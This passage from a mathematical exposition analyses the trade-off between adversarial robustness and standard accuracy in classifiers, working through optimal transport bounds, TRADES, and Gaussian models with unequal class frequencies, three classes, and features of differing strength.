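The accuracy loss jumps from zero to about 25 percentage points as r passes w/4, but robustness barely improves at first. At r = 0.3w, a designer gives up 30 points of standard accuracy to gain 10 points of robust accuracy, which few designers would want.

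One of Frank's examples, described earlier for a single radius, provides an outside check. A −1 interval of width 1/2 lies between two +1 stretches, where inputs are three times as dense. Frank finds that always answering +1 becomes optimal at a radius of 1/8, again a quarter of the interval's width. Robustness and accuracy already conflict below that radius, because the optimal robust classifier moves each border inwards by ε and so answers −1 on a narrower interval. At ε = 0.05, this classifier has a robust error of 4% and a standard error of 2%, while the Bayes classifier has a robust error of 8% and a standard error of zero.

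The difference comes from the densities. At each border, the Bayes classifier loses a strip of width ε on both sides. The narrowed classifier loses nothing on the +1 side and a strip of width 2ε on the −1 side, which gives it higher robust accuracy if −1 inputs are sparser than +1 inputs. When the densities are equal, as in the alternating example, the two classifiers have the same robust accuracy. The absence of conflict at small radii therefore depends on equal densities as well as on the width of the intervals.

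### From pairs to optimal transport

The bound depends on how we choose the pairs. If we had paired each input with its mirror image across the nearest border, any input further than r from the border would have been too far from its partner, and the bound would have been only r/w, half the correct value. Finding the pairing that gives the best bound is a problem in optimal transport, the branch of mathematics that studies the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another.

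Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, applied this idea to any two equally frequent classes. A coupling is a rule for drawing two inputs together, X₊ and X₋, such that X₊ on its own has the distribution of the +1 class and X₋ that of the −1 class. A pair costs 0 if some point is within the adversary's reach from both inputs, and 1 otherwise. For an adversary limited by a norm, the cost is 0 exactly when the inputs are at most 2ε apart. The transport cost is the smallest average cost of any coupling:

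C(ε) = minimum over couplings of Pr[ ‖X₊ − X₋‖ > 2ε ]

Any classifier loses at least one member of every pair with cost 0. Such pairs make up a fraction 1 − C(ε) of the best coupling, and each class accounts for half of the data, so the robust error is at least half of that fraction. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that some classifier attains the bound:

smallest robust error = ½ (1 − C(ε))

In the alternating example, C is 1 − 4r/w for r up to w/4 and 0 beyond that, which gives the values found above. With no adversary, the cost of a pair is 0 only if its two inputs are identical, so C is the total variation distance between the classes, a standard measure of how little they overlap. The formula then gives the ordinary Bayes error.

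With finitely many inputs, we can see why the bound is attainable. We can draw a line between every two inputs with opposite labels that the adversary can move to the same point. Any classifier must be vulnerable to the adversary on at least one end of every line. Conversely, if a set of inputs includes an end of every line, some classifier is vulnerable only on that set, because no two of the other inputs conflict. By the König–Egerváry theorem, a classical result on matchings, the smallest such set is as large as the largest collection of lines that share no ends. Bhagoji and colleagues note that their theorem is essentially this result in the finite case, and they used a matching algorithm to compute bounds for image datasets.

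Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, extends the inequality to any attack that can be described as a set of permitted substitutions of one input for another. For an adversary limited by distance, this version loses the factor of two in the distance because it pairs only inputs within ε of each other, where the adversary can turn one directly into the other. The bound is still valid but can be too low. On the alternating labels, it gives r/w at small radii, the same as mirror images.

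Dohmatob also points out that the transport formula of Bhagoji and colleagues, unlike most earlier limits on robustness, applies to classifiers that make no mistakes on ordinary inputs. Those earlier limits derive adversarial examples from such mistakes, so they do not cover the Bayes classifier on alternating labels, which makes none.

The formula gives only the smallest robust error, which is not enough to show that robustness conflicts with accuracy. At r = w/8, for example, that error is 25%, and the Bayes classifier attains it.

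### What the TRADES objective does with this example

TRADES trains a score function f, whose sign is the prediction. It looks for the f that minimises

average of { φ( f(x) · y ) + max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of φ( f(x) · f(x′) / λ ) }

where φ is a loss function that decreases as its argument grows, such as the hinge loss max(0, 1 − a). The first term rewards agreement with the label. The second penalises a classifier if its score changes sign, or comes close to doing so, within the adversary's reach. It compares the score at x′ with the score at x and does not use the label. A constant classifier can therefore satisfy the second term completely while being wrong half the time.

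Zhang and colleagues state that on the alternating labels the solution tends to the Bayes classifier as λ goes to infinity and to the constant classifier as λ goes to zero. A simple case shows how. Use the hinge loss and allow only the scores +1 and −1. A correct answer then costs 0 in the first term and a wrong one costs 2. In the second term, an input costs 1 + 1/λ if the adversary can change the prediction there, and max(0, 1 − 1/λ) otherwise. The totals are

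Bayes classifier: 1 + 1/λ

always +1: 1 + max(0, 1 − 1/λ)

As λ goes to infinity, these totals approach 1 and 2, so the Bayes classifier has the lower total. As λ goes to zero, the first total grows without limit while the second stays at 1. The two are equal at λ = 2. By the pairing argument, no third classifier has a lower total than both, so the solution switches from one classifier to the other at that value.

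(Restricting the scores matters for the first limit. If scores can be arbitrarily large, the hinge loss gives a better total than the Bayes classifier, at every finite λ, to a function that is barely positive on the −1 intervals and enormous on the +1 intervals. That function predicts +1 everywhere.)

On real images the transition was gradual. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 0.031 while raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5. Robust accuracy rose from 26.53% to 50.64%, and standard accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%. On MNIST, at a radius of 0.1, robust accuracy rose from 91.09% to 95.65%, and standard accuracy fell only from 99.41% to 99.16%. Zhang and colleagues took these results as confirming their theory of the trade-off, but the results, like the earlier figures from Tsipras and colleagues, cannot establish that robustness and accuracy conflict.

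The alternating labels illustrate the method, but its guarantees do not depend on them. The main guarantee, Theorem 3.1, bounds how far a classifier's robust error exceeds the Bayes error. With the hinge loss, the excess is at most the first term of the objective, minus that term's smallest possible value, plus the second term. This holds for any score function, any positive λ and any data distribution, with or without a conflict between robustness and accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the bound cannot be improved in general, using a different distribution whose inputs all lie at two points.

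### Whether the adversary has changed the true label

Every successful attack on the Bayes classifier in this example moves the input to a place where the other label is correct. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* objects to counting such attacks. Suppose that x has the label +1 and a point very close to it has the label −1. A classifier that is right about both has to change its answer somewhere between them, and the usual definition then treats it as fragile. The paper argues that this creates "the illusion of a trade-off". Its own definition ignores perturbations that change the true label, so the Bayes classifier has no adversarial risk on the alternating labels, and robustness no longer conflicts with accuracy.

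The objection is stronger here than against the weak-feature model, because the perturbed input has a definite label of its own and the Bayes classifier returns it. In the weak-feature model, a perturbed input could have come from either class, so the classifier has to pick the more likely one.

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* also studies the usual definition. It proves that accuracy and robustness do not conflict if almost no input lies within ε of a point where the Bayes classifier gives a different answer. It also proves that, without this margin, another classifier becomes preferable to the Bayes classifier once boundary error is weighted heavily enough relative to standard error. The alternating labels lack the margin at every positive radius, yet accuracy and robustness do not conflict at radii up to w/4. This is consistent with the second result because robust error gives boundary error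 a weight of exactly one, which is too small at these radii to make another classifier preferable.

In this example, narrowing each −1 region by r on both sides, for some r below w/4, lowers the boundary error by r/w and raises the standard error by the same amount, so any weight above one on the boundary error favours the narrowed classifier. A lack of margin is therefore a reason to check for a conflict between accuracy and robustness, but confirming one still requires comparing robust errors.

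Another response to the objection is to drop the fixed radius. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) defines the "neighborhood preserving Bayes optimal classifier", which can be thought of as the most robust classifier that keeps the accuracy of the Bayes classifier. It protects each input within a region that depends on the data, and its robust accuracy over those regions equals the Bayes accuracy. When labels alternate, these regions must stop at the borders between intervals, so the classifier offers no protection against an adversary who can cross a border.

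As with the weak features, that protection matters only if the original label stays correct after the attack. Suppose half of a depot's parcels have even codes and must go north, the other half have odd codes and must go south, and someone may alter any code by one. If the sorter can use only the code, no rule can guarantee that more than half the parcels reach the right place. Sending them all north guarantees half.

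## Gaussian classes of unequal frequency

When labels alternate, accuracy and robustness are compatible at small radii only because inputs of both labels are equally dense near every border. Dobriban and colleagues studied a smoother case of unequal density, in which two classes have the same shape but one is more common. For L2 perturbations, they found the exact optimal robust classifier among all classifiers.

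The label is +1 with probability π and −1 with probability 1 − π. Inputs with label y are normally distributed around yμ, with variance 1 in every direction, so the two classes are equally large round clouds centred at μ and −μ. Write m for the length of μ, and let

q = log((1 − π)/π)

This is the logarithm of the odds against +1. It is zero when the classes are equally frequent and positive when +1 is the rarer class, as it is from here on.

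Only an input's position along the line through the two centres helps to predict its label. Call this position s, so that the centres are at m and −m. The Bayes classifier answers +1 when

s > q/(2m)

By Theorem 4.1, for any radius ε below m, an optimal robust classifier answers +1 when

s > q/(2(m − ε))

The classifier with the smallest robust error is the Bayes classifier for a mixture with centres at m − ε and −(m − ε), and its robust error equals the Bayes error of that mixture. Once ε reaches m, the adversary can make the two class distributions coincide, and no classifier has a lower robust error than one that always predicts the more common label.

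### Why no other classifier does better

The proof takes an arbitrary classifier and replaces it with a single threshold on s that is at least as good. Let S₋ be the region where the original classifier answers −1 and S₊ the region where it answers +1. The adversary can defeat the classifier on a +1 input if some point of S₋ lies within ε of it. In other words, the input lies in the region we get by growing S₋ by ε in every direction. With P₊ and P₋ for the distributions of the two classes,

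robust error = π · P₊(S₋ grown by ε) + (1 − π) · P₋(S₊ grown by ε)

The first step uses the classical fact that, among all regions of equal probability under a normal distribution, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when the regions are expanded by the same distance. For example, consider three sets on a line that each have probability 20% under the standard normal distribution, and move their boundaries outward by 0.5. The probability of the half-line below −0.84 rises to 36.6%, that of the two tails beyond ±1.28 rises to 43.4%, and that of the interval between −0.25 and 0.25 rises to 54.9%.

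So we can replace S₋ with a half-space H₋ that has the same probability under P₊, and S₊ with a half-space H₊ that has the same probability under P₋. We can choose the direction of both half-spaces, so let H₋ be the points where s is below one threshold and H₊ the points where s is above another. The standard error on each class stays the same, and the robust error on each class does not rise.

But we chose the two half-spaces separately, so there might be a gap between them where the new classifier has no answer. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in hypothesis testing, rules this out. It implies that, among all regions with a given probability under P₊, the one with the largest probability under P₋ consists of the points where the density of P₋ is highest relative to that of P₊. Here those are the points with the lowest s, which is exactly how we built H₋. Therefore

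P₋(H₋) ≥ P₋(S₋) = 1 − P₋(S₊) = 1 − P₋(H₊)

The probabilities of H₋ and H₊ under P₋ add up to at least 1, so the half-spaces must meet or overlap. If they overlap, putting the threshold anywhere in the overlap shrinks both regions, so no error increases.

This gives Lemma 4.2, which states that for every classifier, some threshold on s has standard and robust errors no larger than the classifier's. The construction does not depend on ε, so the same threshold is at least as good as the original classifier at every radius.

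What remains is a problem on a line. A threshold at t has

robust error = π · Φ(t + ε − m) + (1 − π) · Φ(−(t − ε + m))

The radius ε appears only in m − ε, so this is the standard error of the same threshold when the centres are at m − ε and −(m − ε). The best threshold is therefore the Bayes threshold for those centres, as the theorem states.

*The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) gives a shorter proof of the second half of this result, adapted from earlier work on equally frequent classes. The proof is for L-infinity perturbations, but it also works for L2. If an adversary moves every input by ε straight towards the other class's centre, a classifier's error is its standard error on the mixture with the closer centres, which is at least the Bayes error of that mixture. The classifier's robust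 error is at least its error against this adversary, so it is also at least that Bayes error. The threshold above attains this bound and is therefore optimal. The shorter proof bounds only the robust error, whereas drawing the Pareto frontier requires bounding the standard and robust errors together, as Lemma 4.2 does.

### Why unequal frequencies cause a conflict

If the classes are equally frequent, q is zero and both thresholds are at zero, whatever the radius. This is the case from the first section in which robustness and accuracy do not conflict.

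With unequal frequencies, the Bayes threshold does not meet the condition for the best robust threshold given there. If we raise it slightly, the ratio of −1 inputs saved from the adversary to +1 inputs lost is

((1 − π)/π)^(ε/m)

This ratio equals 1 only if the classes are equally frequent or there is no adversary. If −1 inputs are four times as common as +1 inputs and the radius is half of m, the ratio is 2. Raising the threshold then corrects two inputs for each one it newly misclassifies, so the Bayes threshold cannot be optimal against the adversary.

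The robust threshold is also the Bayes threshold for classes with the original centres but more unequal frequencies, because dividing q by 1 − ε/m has the same effect as shortening μ. When ε = m/2, q doubles, so odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1. The robust classifier then behaves as if the rarer class made up about 6% of inputs instead of 20%.

Noise can move the threshold in the same way. If we add independent normal noise of variance τ² to every coordinate of the data, the Bayes threshold rises to (1 + τ²)q/(2m), which equals the robust threshold when τ² is ε/(m − ε). (Dobriban and colleagues give a larger variance, m²/(m − ε)² − 1. It makes the Bayes error on the noisy data equal to the smallest robust error, but it moves the threshold too far if the classifier then has to label inputs without the noise.)

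### A worked example

Dobriban and colleagues plot a case with m = 1, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5. Here q is log 4, or about 1.39. The formulas give these results:

| | Bayes classifier | Optimal robust classifier | Always −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.69 | 1.39 | none |
| Standard error | 11.2% | 13.7% | 20% |
| Robust error | 20.8% | 18.6% | 20% |
| Standard error on +1 inputs | 37.9% | 65.0% | 100% |
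| Standard error on −1 inputs | 4.5% | 0.9% | 0% |

Optimizing for robustness lowers standard accuracy by 2.5 points and raises robust accuracy by 2.2 points. By Lemma 4.2, every optimal robust classifier has a standard error of at least 13.7%, so the loss of accuracy is not specific to linear classifiers.

The Bayes classifier is less robust than one that always outputs −1 for every perturbation radius above about 0.46. The optimal robust classifier outperforms this constant classifier by only 1.4 points.

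All the lost accuracy comes from the rarer class, +1. The robust classifier misclassifies 65% of unperturbed +1 inputs, up from 38%. It predicts −1 even at s = 1, the centre of the +1 cloud, where +1 is the correct label 65% of the time. If the rarer class were fraudulent payments, few people would consider this classifier an improvement. Robust error counts every mistake equally, so minimizing it favours the common class. If we gave the two classes equal total weight, the best threshold would be zero at every radius, and the conflict between robustness and accuracy would disappear.

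Frank observes that the boundaries of optimal robust classifiers often lie within ε of a Bayes boundary, and proves this for inputs spread uniformly over an interval and for labels without noise. In the Gaussian example, however, the boundary moves by 0.69, which is more than the ε of 0.5.

Frank's conditions, which the first section described for a single threshold, also show that on a line this optimal robust classifier is essentially the only one. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) shows that, for distributions with a density, minimizing a convex loss such as the hinge loss under attack reliably minimizes the robust error only if the optimal robust classifier is unique in this sense.

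### The frontier between the two errors

Since some threshold is at least as good as any given classifier on both errors, the Pareto frontier consists entirely of thresholds. In the example these run from 0.69 to 1.39:

| Threshold | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 11.2% | 20.8% |
| 0.8 | 11.3% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 11.8% | 19.2% |
| 1.2 | 12.7% | 18.7% |
| 1.39 | 13.7% | 18.6% |

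On a graph with robust error on the horizontal axis and standard error on the vertical axis, the Bayes classifier is at the lower right end of the frontier. From there the curve runs left almost level, then bends upwards and is almost vertical when it reaches the optimal robust classifier at the upper left. Raising the threshold past 1.39 increases both errors, and the curve turns back towards the constant classifier, where both are 20%. Lowering the threshold below 0.69 also increases both errors.

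By raising the threshold from 0.69 to 1.0, a designer can get three quarters of the total gain in robustness with about a quarter of the total loss in accuracy. Raising it from 1.2 to 1.39 lowers accuracy by a whole percentage point and improves robustness by only a tenth of a point. This happens because the standard and robust errors are each flat near their own minimum, so accuracy barely falls in the first small step away from the Bayes threshold, and robustness barely improves in the last small step towards the robust threshold.

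One compromise is to minimize a weighted sum of the two errors. Dobriban and colleagues show that the best classifier for this sum is still a threshold, and that the best threshold is unique, although it no longer has a simple formula. With equal weights, the best threshold in this example is about 0.98.

### How the loss depends on the frequencies

The loss is zero for equally frequent classes, but it does not keep growing as one class becomes rarer. With m = 1 and ε = 0.5 as before:

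| Frequency of the rarer class | Standard error, Bayes | Standard error, optimal robust | Robust error, Bayes | Robust error, optimal robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| 40% | 15.4% | 15.8% | 29.8% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 13.9% | 15.4% | 26.5% | 25.3% |
| 20% | 11.2% | 13.7% | 20.8% | 18.6% |
| 10% | 7.0% | 8.9% | 12.2% | 9.9% |

The loss of standard accuracy peaks at about 2.5 percentage points, when the rarer class makes up roughly 18% of inputs. If that class is rarer still, the loss is smaller, because even a classifier that always predicts the more common class misclassifies few inputs.

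In ordinary classification, the Bayes error for this problem is highest when the classes are equally frequent, so unequal frequencies always make it easier. Hosseini and colleagues found that the standard error of the optimal robust classifier can instead have a local minimum at equal frequencies, rising on either side before it falls again. Their Theorem 4 gives the exact condition for this regime, which they call "surprising". They use an L-infinity adversary, but all Lp norms agree in one dimension, where the condition reduces to ε > m/2.

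At a radius of 0.75, the optimal robust classifier has a standard error of 15.9% when the classes are equally frequent, 19.1% when the rarer class has a frequency of 40%, 22.9% at 30% and 19.2% at 20%. Its threshold is 2q, which moves quickly away from zero as the classes become unequal. At 30% the threshold is 1.69, and the classifier misses three quarters of the +1 inputs. Its robust error is then 29.6%, hardly better than the 30% of a constant classifier, and its standard accuracy is nine percentage points below the best achievable.

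Moving the centres farther apart nearly removes the conflict, even if the class frequencies stay the same. With m = 3 instead of 1, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, robustness lowers accuracy by only about a thousandth of a percentage point. Few inputs then lie between the two thresholds, so the choice of threshold barely changes accuracy.

### Three classes on a line

With a third class, accuracy and robustness can conflict even when the classes are equally frequent. Dobriban and colleagues place three Gaussian classes along a line, centred at λ₋ < 0, 0 and λ₊ > 0, with frequencies π₋, π₀ and π₊. The Bayes classifier is a linear interval classifier, their term for one that outputs −1 below a threshold c₋, +1 above a threshold c₊ and 0 in between. If the middle class is rare enough, the two thresholds coincide and the classifier never outputs 0.

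Theorem 5.1 finds the most robust classifier of this form when ε is less than half the distance from the middle centre to the nearer outer one. (At larger radii, the best such classifier uses at most two of the three labels.) If the middle interval has width 2ε or less, the adversary can push every middle-class input out of it, so the classifier has no robust accuracy on that class. The interval still takes up space where the classifier could have protected the outer classes, so the best interval of width 2ε or less has width zero.

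If the interval is wider than 2ε, the robust error splits into two separate parts, one for each threshold. Each part is a two-class problem of the kind already solved. That leaves two candidates:

drop the middle class: c₋ = c₊ = (λ₊ + λ₋)/2 + log(π₋/π₊)/(λ₊ − λ₋ − 2ε)

keep the middle class: c₊ = λ₊/2 + log(π₀/π₊)/(λ₊ − 2ε), and c₋ = λ₋/2 − log(π₀/π₋)/(|λ₋| − 2ε)

Dropping is better when π₀ is at most α* times √(π₋π₊), where α* is the value at which the two candidates have equal robust errors. There is no closed formula for α*, but the equation that defines it has only one relevant solution.

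Take centres at −2, 0 and 2, a radius of 0.5 and three equally frequent classes. The classifier that keeps the middle class has thresholds at −1 and 1, the same as the Bayes classifier. The comparison is:

| | Keeps the middle class (Bayes) | Drops the middle class |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 21.2% | 34.9% |
| Robust error | 41.1% | 37.8% |

Robustness and accuracy therefore conflict even though all three classes are equally frequent. The middle class can be attacked across two borders, and each outer class across only one. Never predicting the middle class makes both outer classes harder to attack. At radii below about 0.41, the Bayes classifier is still the most robust linear interval classifier. Above that radius, the most robust classifier of this form changes abruptly, and its standard error rises by almost 14 points.

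A gradual change in the frequencies can cause the same kind of jump. With the radius fixed at 0.5 and the outer classes equally frequent, the most robust linear interval classifier ignores the middle class until that class's frequency reaches about 37.9%. The thresholds then jump from zero to −1.20 and 1.20. Without an adversary, the Bayes classifier ignores the middle class only below a frequency of 6.3%, and its thresholds separate smoothly as the frequency rises from there.

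At the jump, the two candidates have the same robust error, 42.1%, but the one that keeps the middle class is wrong on 21.9% of unperturbed inputs, and the one that drops it is wrong on 39.3%. The Bayes classifier has a standard error of 21.7% and a robust error of 42.2%. So if the middle class is just under the cutoff, choosing the smallest robust error over the Bayes classifier raises standard error by more than 17 points and lowers robust error by about a tenth of a point. A conflict in the strict sense can therefore be a poor reason to give up accuracy.

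### Which of these results cover every classifier

For two classes and L2 perturbations, Theorem 4.1 and the frontier cover every classifier, however complex. (For L-infinity perturbations, the paper's general result covers linear classifiers only.)

Dobriban and colleagues also ask what a nearly optimal classifier must look like. Their Theorem 4.3 concerns two classes on a line and classifiers whose regions are unions of intervals, with endpoints between −M and M and every interval wider than 2ε. For each region they measure how much probability separates it from the nearest half-line, and call this γ₋ for S₋ and γ₊ for S₊. Then

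robust error ≥ Bayes error + cτ · (π γ₋² + (1 − π) γ₊²)

where τ = ε · exp(−(M + m)ε − ε²/2) and c is a positive constant whose value they do not give. They conclude that even deep networks must be essentially linear to be approximately optimal in this setting.

The theorem supports a weaker conclusion, because the bound starts from the Bayes error (11.2% in the worked example) instead of the smallest robust error (18.6%). A classifier could match the smallest robust error and still be 7.4 points above the starting point of the bound, so the bound alone does not force its regions to be close to half-lines. Complexity cannot help here, however, since Lemma 4.2 supplies a threshold that is at least as good as any complex classifier.

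In the example with three equally frequent classes, the Bayes classifier has a robust error of 41.1% and another classifier has 37.8%. This difference is enough to show that accuracy and robustness conflict, even if neither classifier is the most robust one possible. The size of the unavoidable loss in accuracy is less certain, because a nonlinear classifier might be more robust than both, or as robust as the second and more accurate.

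Two theorems narrow this possibility. Theorem 5.4 shows that the classifier from Theorem 5.1 has the smallest robust error among all classifiers that either never answer 0 or keep their −1 and +1 regions more than 2ε apart, including many nonlinear ones. The proof follows the two-class proof, replacing the outer regions with half-spaces. But this method cannot cover every classifier. In one counterexample, the centres are at −1, 0 and 1, the radius is 0.3, and the classifier answers −1 below 1, +1 from 1 to 2.15, 0 from 2.15 to 4, and +1 above 4. No linear interval classifier is at least as robust as this one on all three classes at once. Still, when the middle class makes up half of the data and each outer class a quarter, this classifier's robust error is 71.1%, compared with 49.5% for the best linear interval classifier.

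Theorem 5.7 covers every classifier, but only if the middle class is rare enough. Its proof resembles the shorter two-class argument. An adversary moves both outer classes towards the middle by ε, and the Bayes classifier for the resulting mixture ignores the middle class. In the example with centres at −2, 0 and 2, the proof works up to a middle-class frequency of about 14%. Between 14% and 37.9%, ignoring the middle class is best among the classifiers of Theorem 5.4, but the paper does not rule out a better classifier outside that family.

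Moving the centres cannot settle the remaining cases in general. For three equally frequent classes at −1, 0 and 1 with a radius of 0.3, no shift of the centres by up to 0.3 produces a Bayes error above 49.1%, while every linear interval classifier has a robust error of at least 49.5%. The paper gives 56% for this minimum, but that is the robust error of a classifier that uses all three classes. A classifier that never predicts the middle class reaches 49.5%, so the example still works, but narrowly. Dobriban and colleagues conjecture that the classifier from Theorem 5.1 is optimal among all classifiers.

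Their second conjecture is that for three equally frequent classes whose centres form an equilateral triangle, the Bayes classifier is also the optimal robust classifier, so accuracy and robustness would not conflict. In this arrangement, no class lies between the other two, and each borders the others in the same way. If the conjecture is right, equal frequencies prevent a conflict for three classes only when the positions of the classes are also symmetric.

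## Gaussian classes whose features differ in strength or noise

If two Gaussian classes are equally frequent and equally noisy in every direction, an L2 adversary creates no conflict between accuracy and robustness. A different norm or uneven noise can create one, even if the classes remain equally frequent. Bhagoji and colleagues found a single rule for the optimal robust classifier in all of these cases.

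The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and inputs with label y follow N(yμ, Σ). The covariance matrix Σ, which is the same for both classes, gives the variance of each feature and how the noise in different features varies together.

### The error of a linear classifier

A linear classifier predicts the sign of the weighted sum w·x. For an input with label +1, this sum is normal with mean w·μ and variance wᵀΣw. The adversary can lower it by at most ε‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm, the largest change in the sum that a perturbation of size 1 can cause. Against an L-infinity adversary the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, because every feature can move at once. Against an L2 adversary it is the Euclidean length of w. Inputs with label −1 are a mirror image, so

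standard error = Φ(−w·μ / √(wᵀΣw))

robust error = Φ(−(w·μ − ε‖w‖\*) / √(wᵀΣw))

The standard error depends only on the ratio of signal to noise. The robust error also depends on how easily the adversary can move the sum, so a feature that lowers the standard error can raise the robust error.

### The direction of the most robust classifier

For any vector v, let

D(v) = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

D(v) is the length of v measured in standard deviations of the noise, so D(μ) is half the distance between the two class centres in these units. The Bayes classifier has weights Σ⁻¹μ and a standard error of Φ(−D(μ)).

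As in the shorter proof for classes of unequal frequency, suppose the adversary subtracts the same allowed shift z from every +1 input and adds it to every −1 input. The class centres move to μ − z and −(μ − z), so every classifier, linear or not, has a robust error of at least Φ(−D(μ − z)). The adversary's best shift, z\*, minimises D(μ − z) and so gives the highest lower bound.

Theorem 2 of Bhagoji and colleagues shows that a linear classifier attains the bound:

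weights of the optimal robust classifier = Σ⁻¹(μ − z\*)

smallest robust error = Φ(−D(μ − z\*))

To see why, call these weights w. No allowed shift z has a larger w·z than z\* does. If one did, moving z\* slightly towards it would bring the centres closer together, and z\* would not have been the best shift. So the most the adversary can take from the weighted sum, ε‖w‖\*, is exactly w·z\*. What remains of the signal is w·(μ − z\*), which equals D(μ − z\*)². The noise has standard deviation D(μ − z\*), so the ratio is D(μ − z\*), as claimed. (One line of the published proof gives the direction with its sign reversed.)

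The theorem holds for any perturbation set that is closed, convex and symmetric about zero and extends in every direction, such as an L2 or L-infinity ball. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) restates it in the form used here.

The lower bound also shows that the optimal robust classifier is essentially unique when the adversary cannot make the two centres coincide. Any classifier with the smallest robust error must be optimal against the fixed shift z\*, so it agrees with the Bayes classifier of the shifted mixture except on a negligible set of inputs. The accuracy lost to robustness is therefore the standard error of this linear classifier minus the Bayes error.

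The weights Σ⁻¹μ and Σ⁻¹(μ − z\*) point in the same direction exactly when z\* is parallel to μ. Accuracy and robustness are therefore compatible if the adversary's best shift moves each class straight towards the other's centre. They conflict if some other shift brings the classes closer together, in units of noise, than this one does.

With L2 perturbations and equal noise in all directions, the adversary does best by shifting inputs straight toward the other class's mean, and the optimal classifier's direction does not change with the radius. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that, more generally, one classifier is optimal at every radius if the perturbation set has the same shape as the noise, so that the adversary may move inputs further in noisier directions. They attribute non-robust features in the Gaussian model to a mismatch between the two shapes. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues independently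 reached a similar conclusion with their own Gaussian model in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019).

### L-infinity changes and features of different strength

Suppose the noise in each feature is independent of the noise in the others. An L-infinity adversary can then treat each feature separately and should move its two class means as close together as the radius allows. If the mean μᵢ is larger than ε in absolute value, the shift is ε. Otherwise the shift is μᵢ itself, which leaves the feature with mean zero in both classes. The remaining signal is

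sign(μᵢ) · max(|μᵢ| − ε, 0)

To weight each feature, the optimal robust classifier subtracts the perturbation radius ε from the feature's mean, stopping at zero, and divides the result by the feature's variance. Statisticians call the subtraction step soft-thresholding. Features with a mean of ε or less get no weight, and among the rest, those with smaller means lose a larger share of their weight. For example, with unit noise and a radius of 0.25, features with means 2 and 0.5 get weights of 1.75 and 0.25, a ratio of 7 to 1 instead of the Bayes classifier's 4 to 1.

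Take one feature with mean 2 and sixteen with mean 0.5, all with unit noise, and an L-infinity radius of 0.5. The sixteen weak features together are exactly as informative as the strong one. Their sum has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 4, the same ratio of 2. The Bayes classifier uses both sources, so

D(μ) = √(2² + 16 × 0.5²) = √8 ≈ 2.83

and its standard error is Φ(−2.83), or 0.2%. Its weights are the means themselves, which add up to 10, so the adversary can take 5 from a signal of 8. The robust error is Φ(−3/√8), or 14.4%.

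Soft-thresholding leaves 1.5 for the strong feature and nothing for the weak ones. The optimal robust classifier is the sign of the strong feature:

| | Bayes classifier | Optimal robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the strong feature | 2 | 1.5 |
| Weight on each weak feature | 0.5 | 0 |
| Standard error | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Robust error | 14.4% | 6.7% |

Optimizing for robustness lowers standard accuracy by about two points and raises robust accuracy by almost eight. As in the weak-feature model of Tsipras and colleagues, the adversary can neutralize all the weak features at once, but here the strong feature is noisy too, and the adversary can weaken it.

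A more powerful adversary does not always create a conflict between robustness and accuracy. An L-infinity perturbation of radius 0.5 on seventeen features has an L2 length of at most 2.06. An L2 adversary with that radius can make all the same changes and many others, which raises the smallest possible robust error to 22.2%. The Bayes classifier still achieves this error, so no accuracy is lost.

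Dan and colleagues also give two distributions that are equally easy to classify without an adversary but differ in whether a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Both have d features with unit noise, and the L-infinity perturbation radius is 6/√d. In the first distribution, every feature has mean 6/√d. In the second, one feature has mean 6 and the rest have mean zero. The Bayes error is about one in a billion in both. (The paper gives 10⁻⁸, but Φ(−6) is closer to 10⁻⁹.) The smallest possible robust error is 1/2 in the first distribution but still close to one in a billion in the second when d is large.

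Neither distribution has a conflict between robustness and accuracy, because all the features that carry signal have equal means, so soft-thresholding scales the mean vector without changing its direction. This holds even if the noise differs from feature to feature, as long as it is independent, because the adversary's best shift does not depend on the variances. Under an L-infinity adversary, the conflict therefore comes from differences in the features' means.

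### How much of the loss a designer can avoid

The optimal robust classifier in the seventeen-feature example ignores the weak features, but giving them a small weight does little harm. If the strong feature has weight 1 and each weak feature has weight u, the weak features add 8u to the signal but let the adversary remove 8u more, so the signal under attack is 1.5 for any u. The weak features reduce robustness only through their noise, which grows with the square of u, while their benefit to standard accuracy grows in proportion to u.

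| Weight of each weak feature | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (optimal robust) | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.9% | 7.1% |
| 0.10 | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| 0.25 (Bayes) | 0.2% | 14.4% |

Setting the weight to 0.05 recovers about two thirds of the lost accuracy and lowers robust accuracy by less than half a point. All the classifiers in the table are linear. The theorem shows that the optimal robust classifier is linear, but a nonlinear classifier might still achieve a better compromise between the two accuracies.

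Nonlinear compromises can be much better when there are many weak features. With 400 weak features instead of sixteen, the optimal robust classifier still has a standard error of 2.3% and a robust error of 6.7%. The fallback rule from the weak-feature model, with its threshold at 0.25, has almost exactly the same robust error and a standard error below one in a million.

With sixteen weak features, the same rule works badly because their average is only two standard deviations from zero. The rule and the linear classifier with a weight of 0.10 both have a standard error of 0.5%, but the rule has a robust error of 20.4%, compared with 8.2% for the linear classifier. The theorem therefore gives the exact loss at the optimum, but that loss overstates the practical difficulty when the weak features are reliable as a group.

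### L2 changes and unequal noise

An L2 adversary who faces weights w does most damage by shifting inputs along w itself, so z\* equals εw/‖w‖. Substituting this into the rule for the optimal weights gives

(Σ + τI)w = μ, with τ = ε/‖w‖

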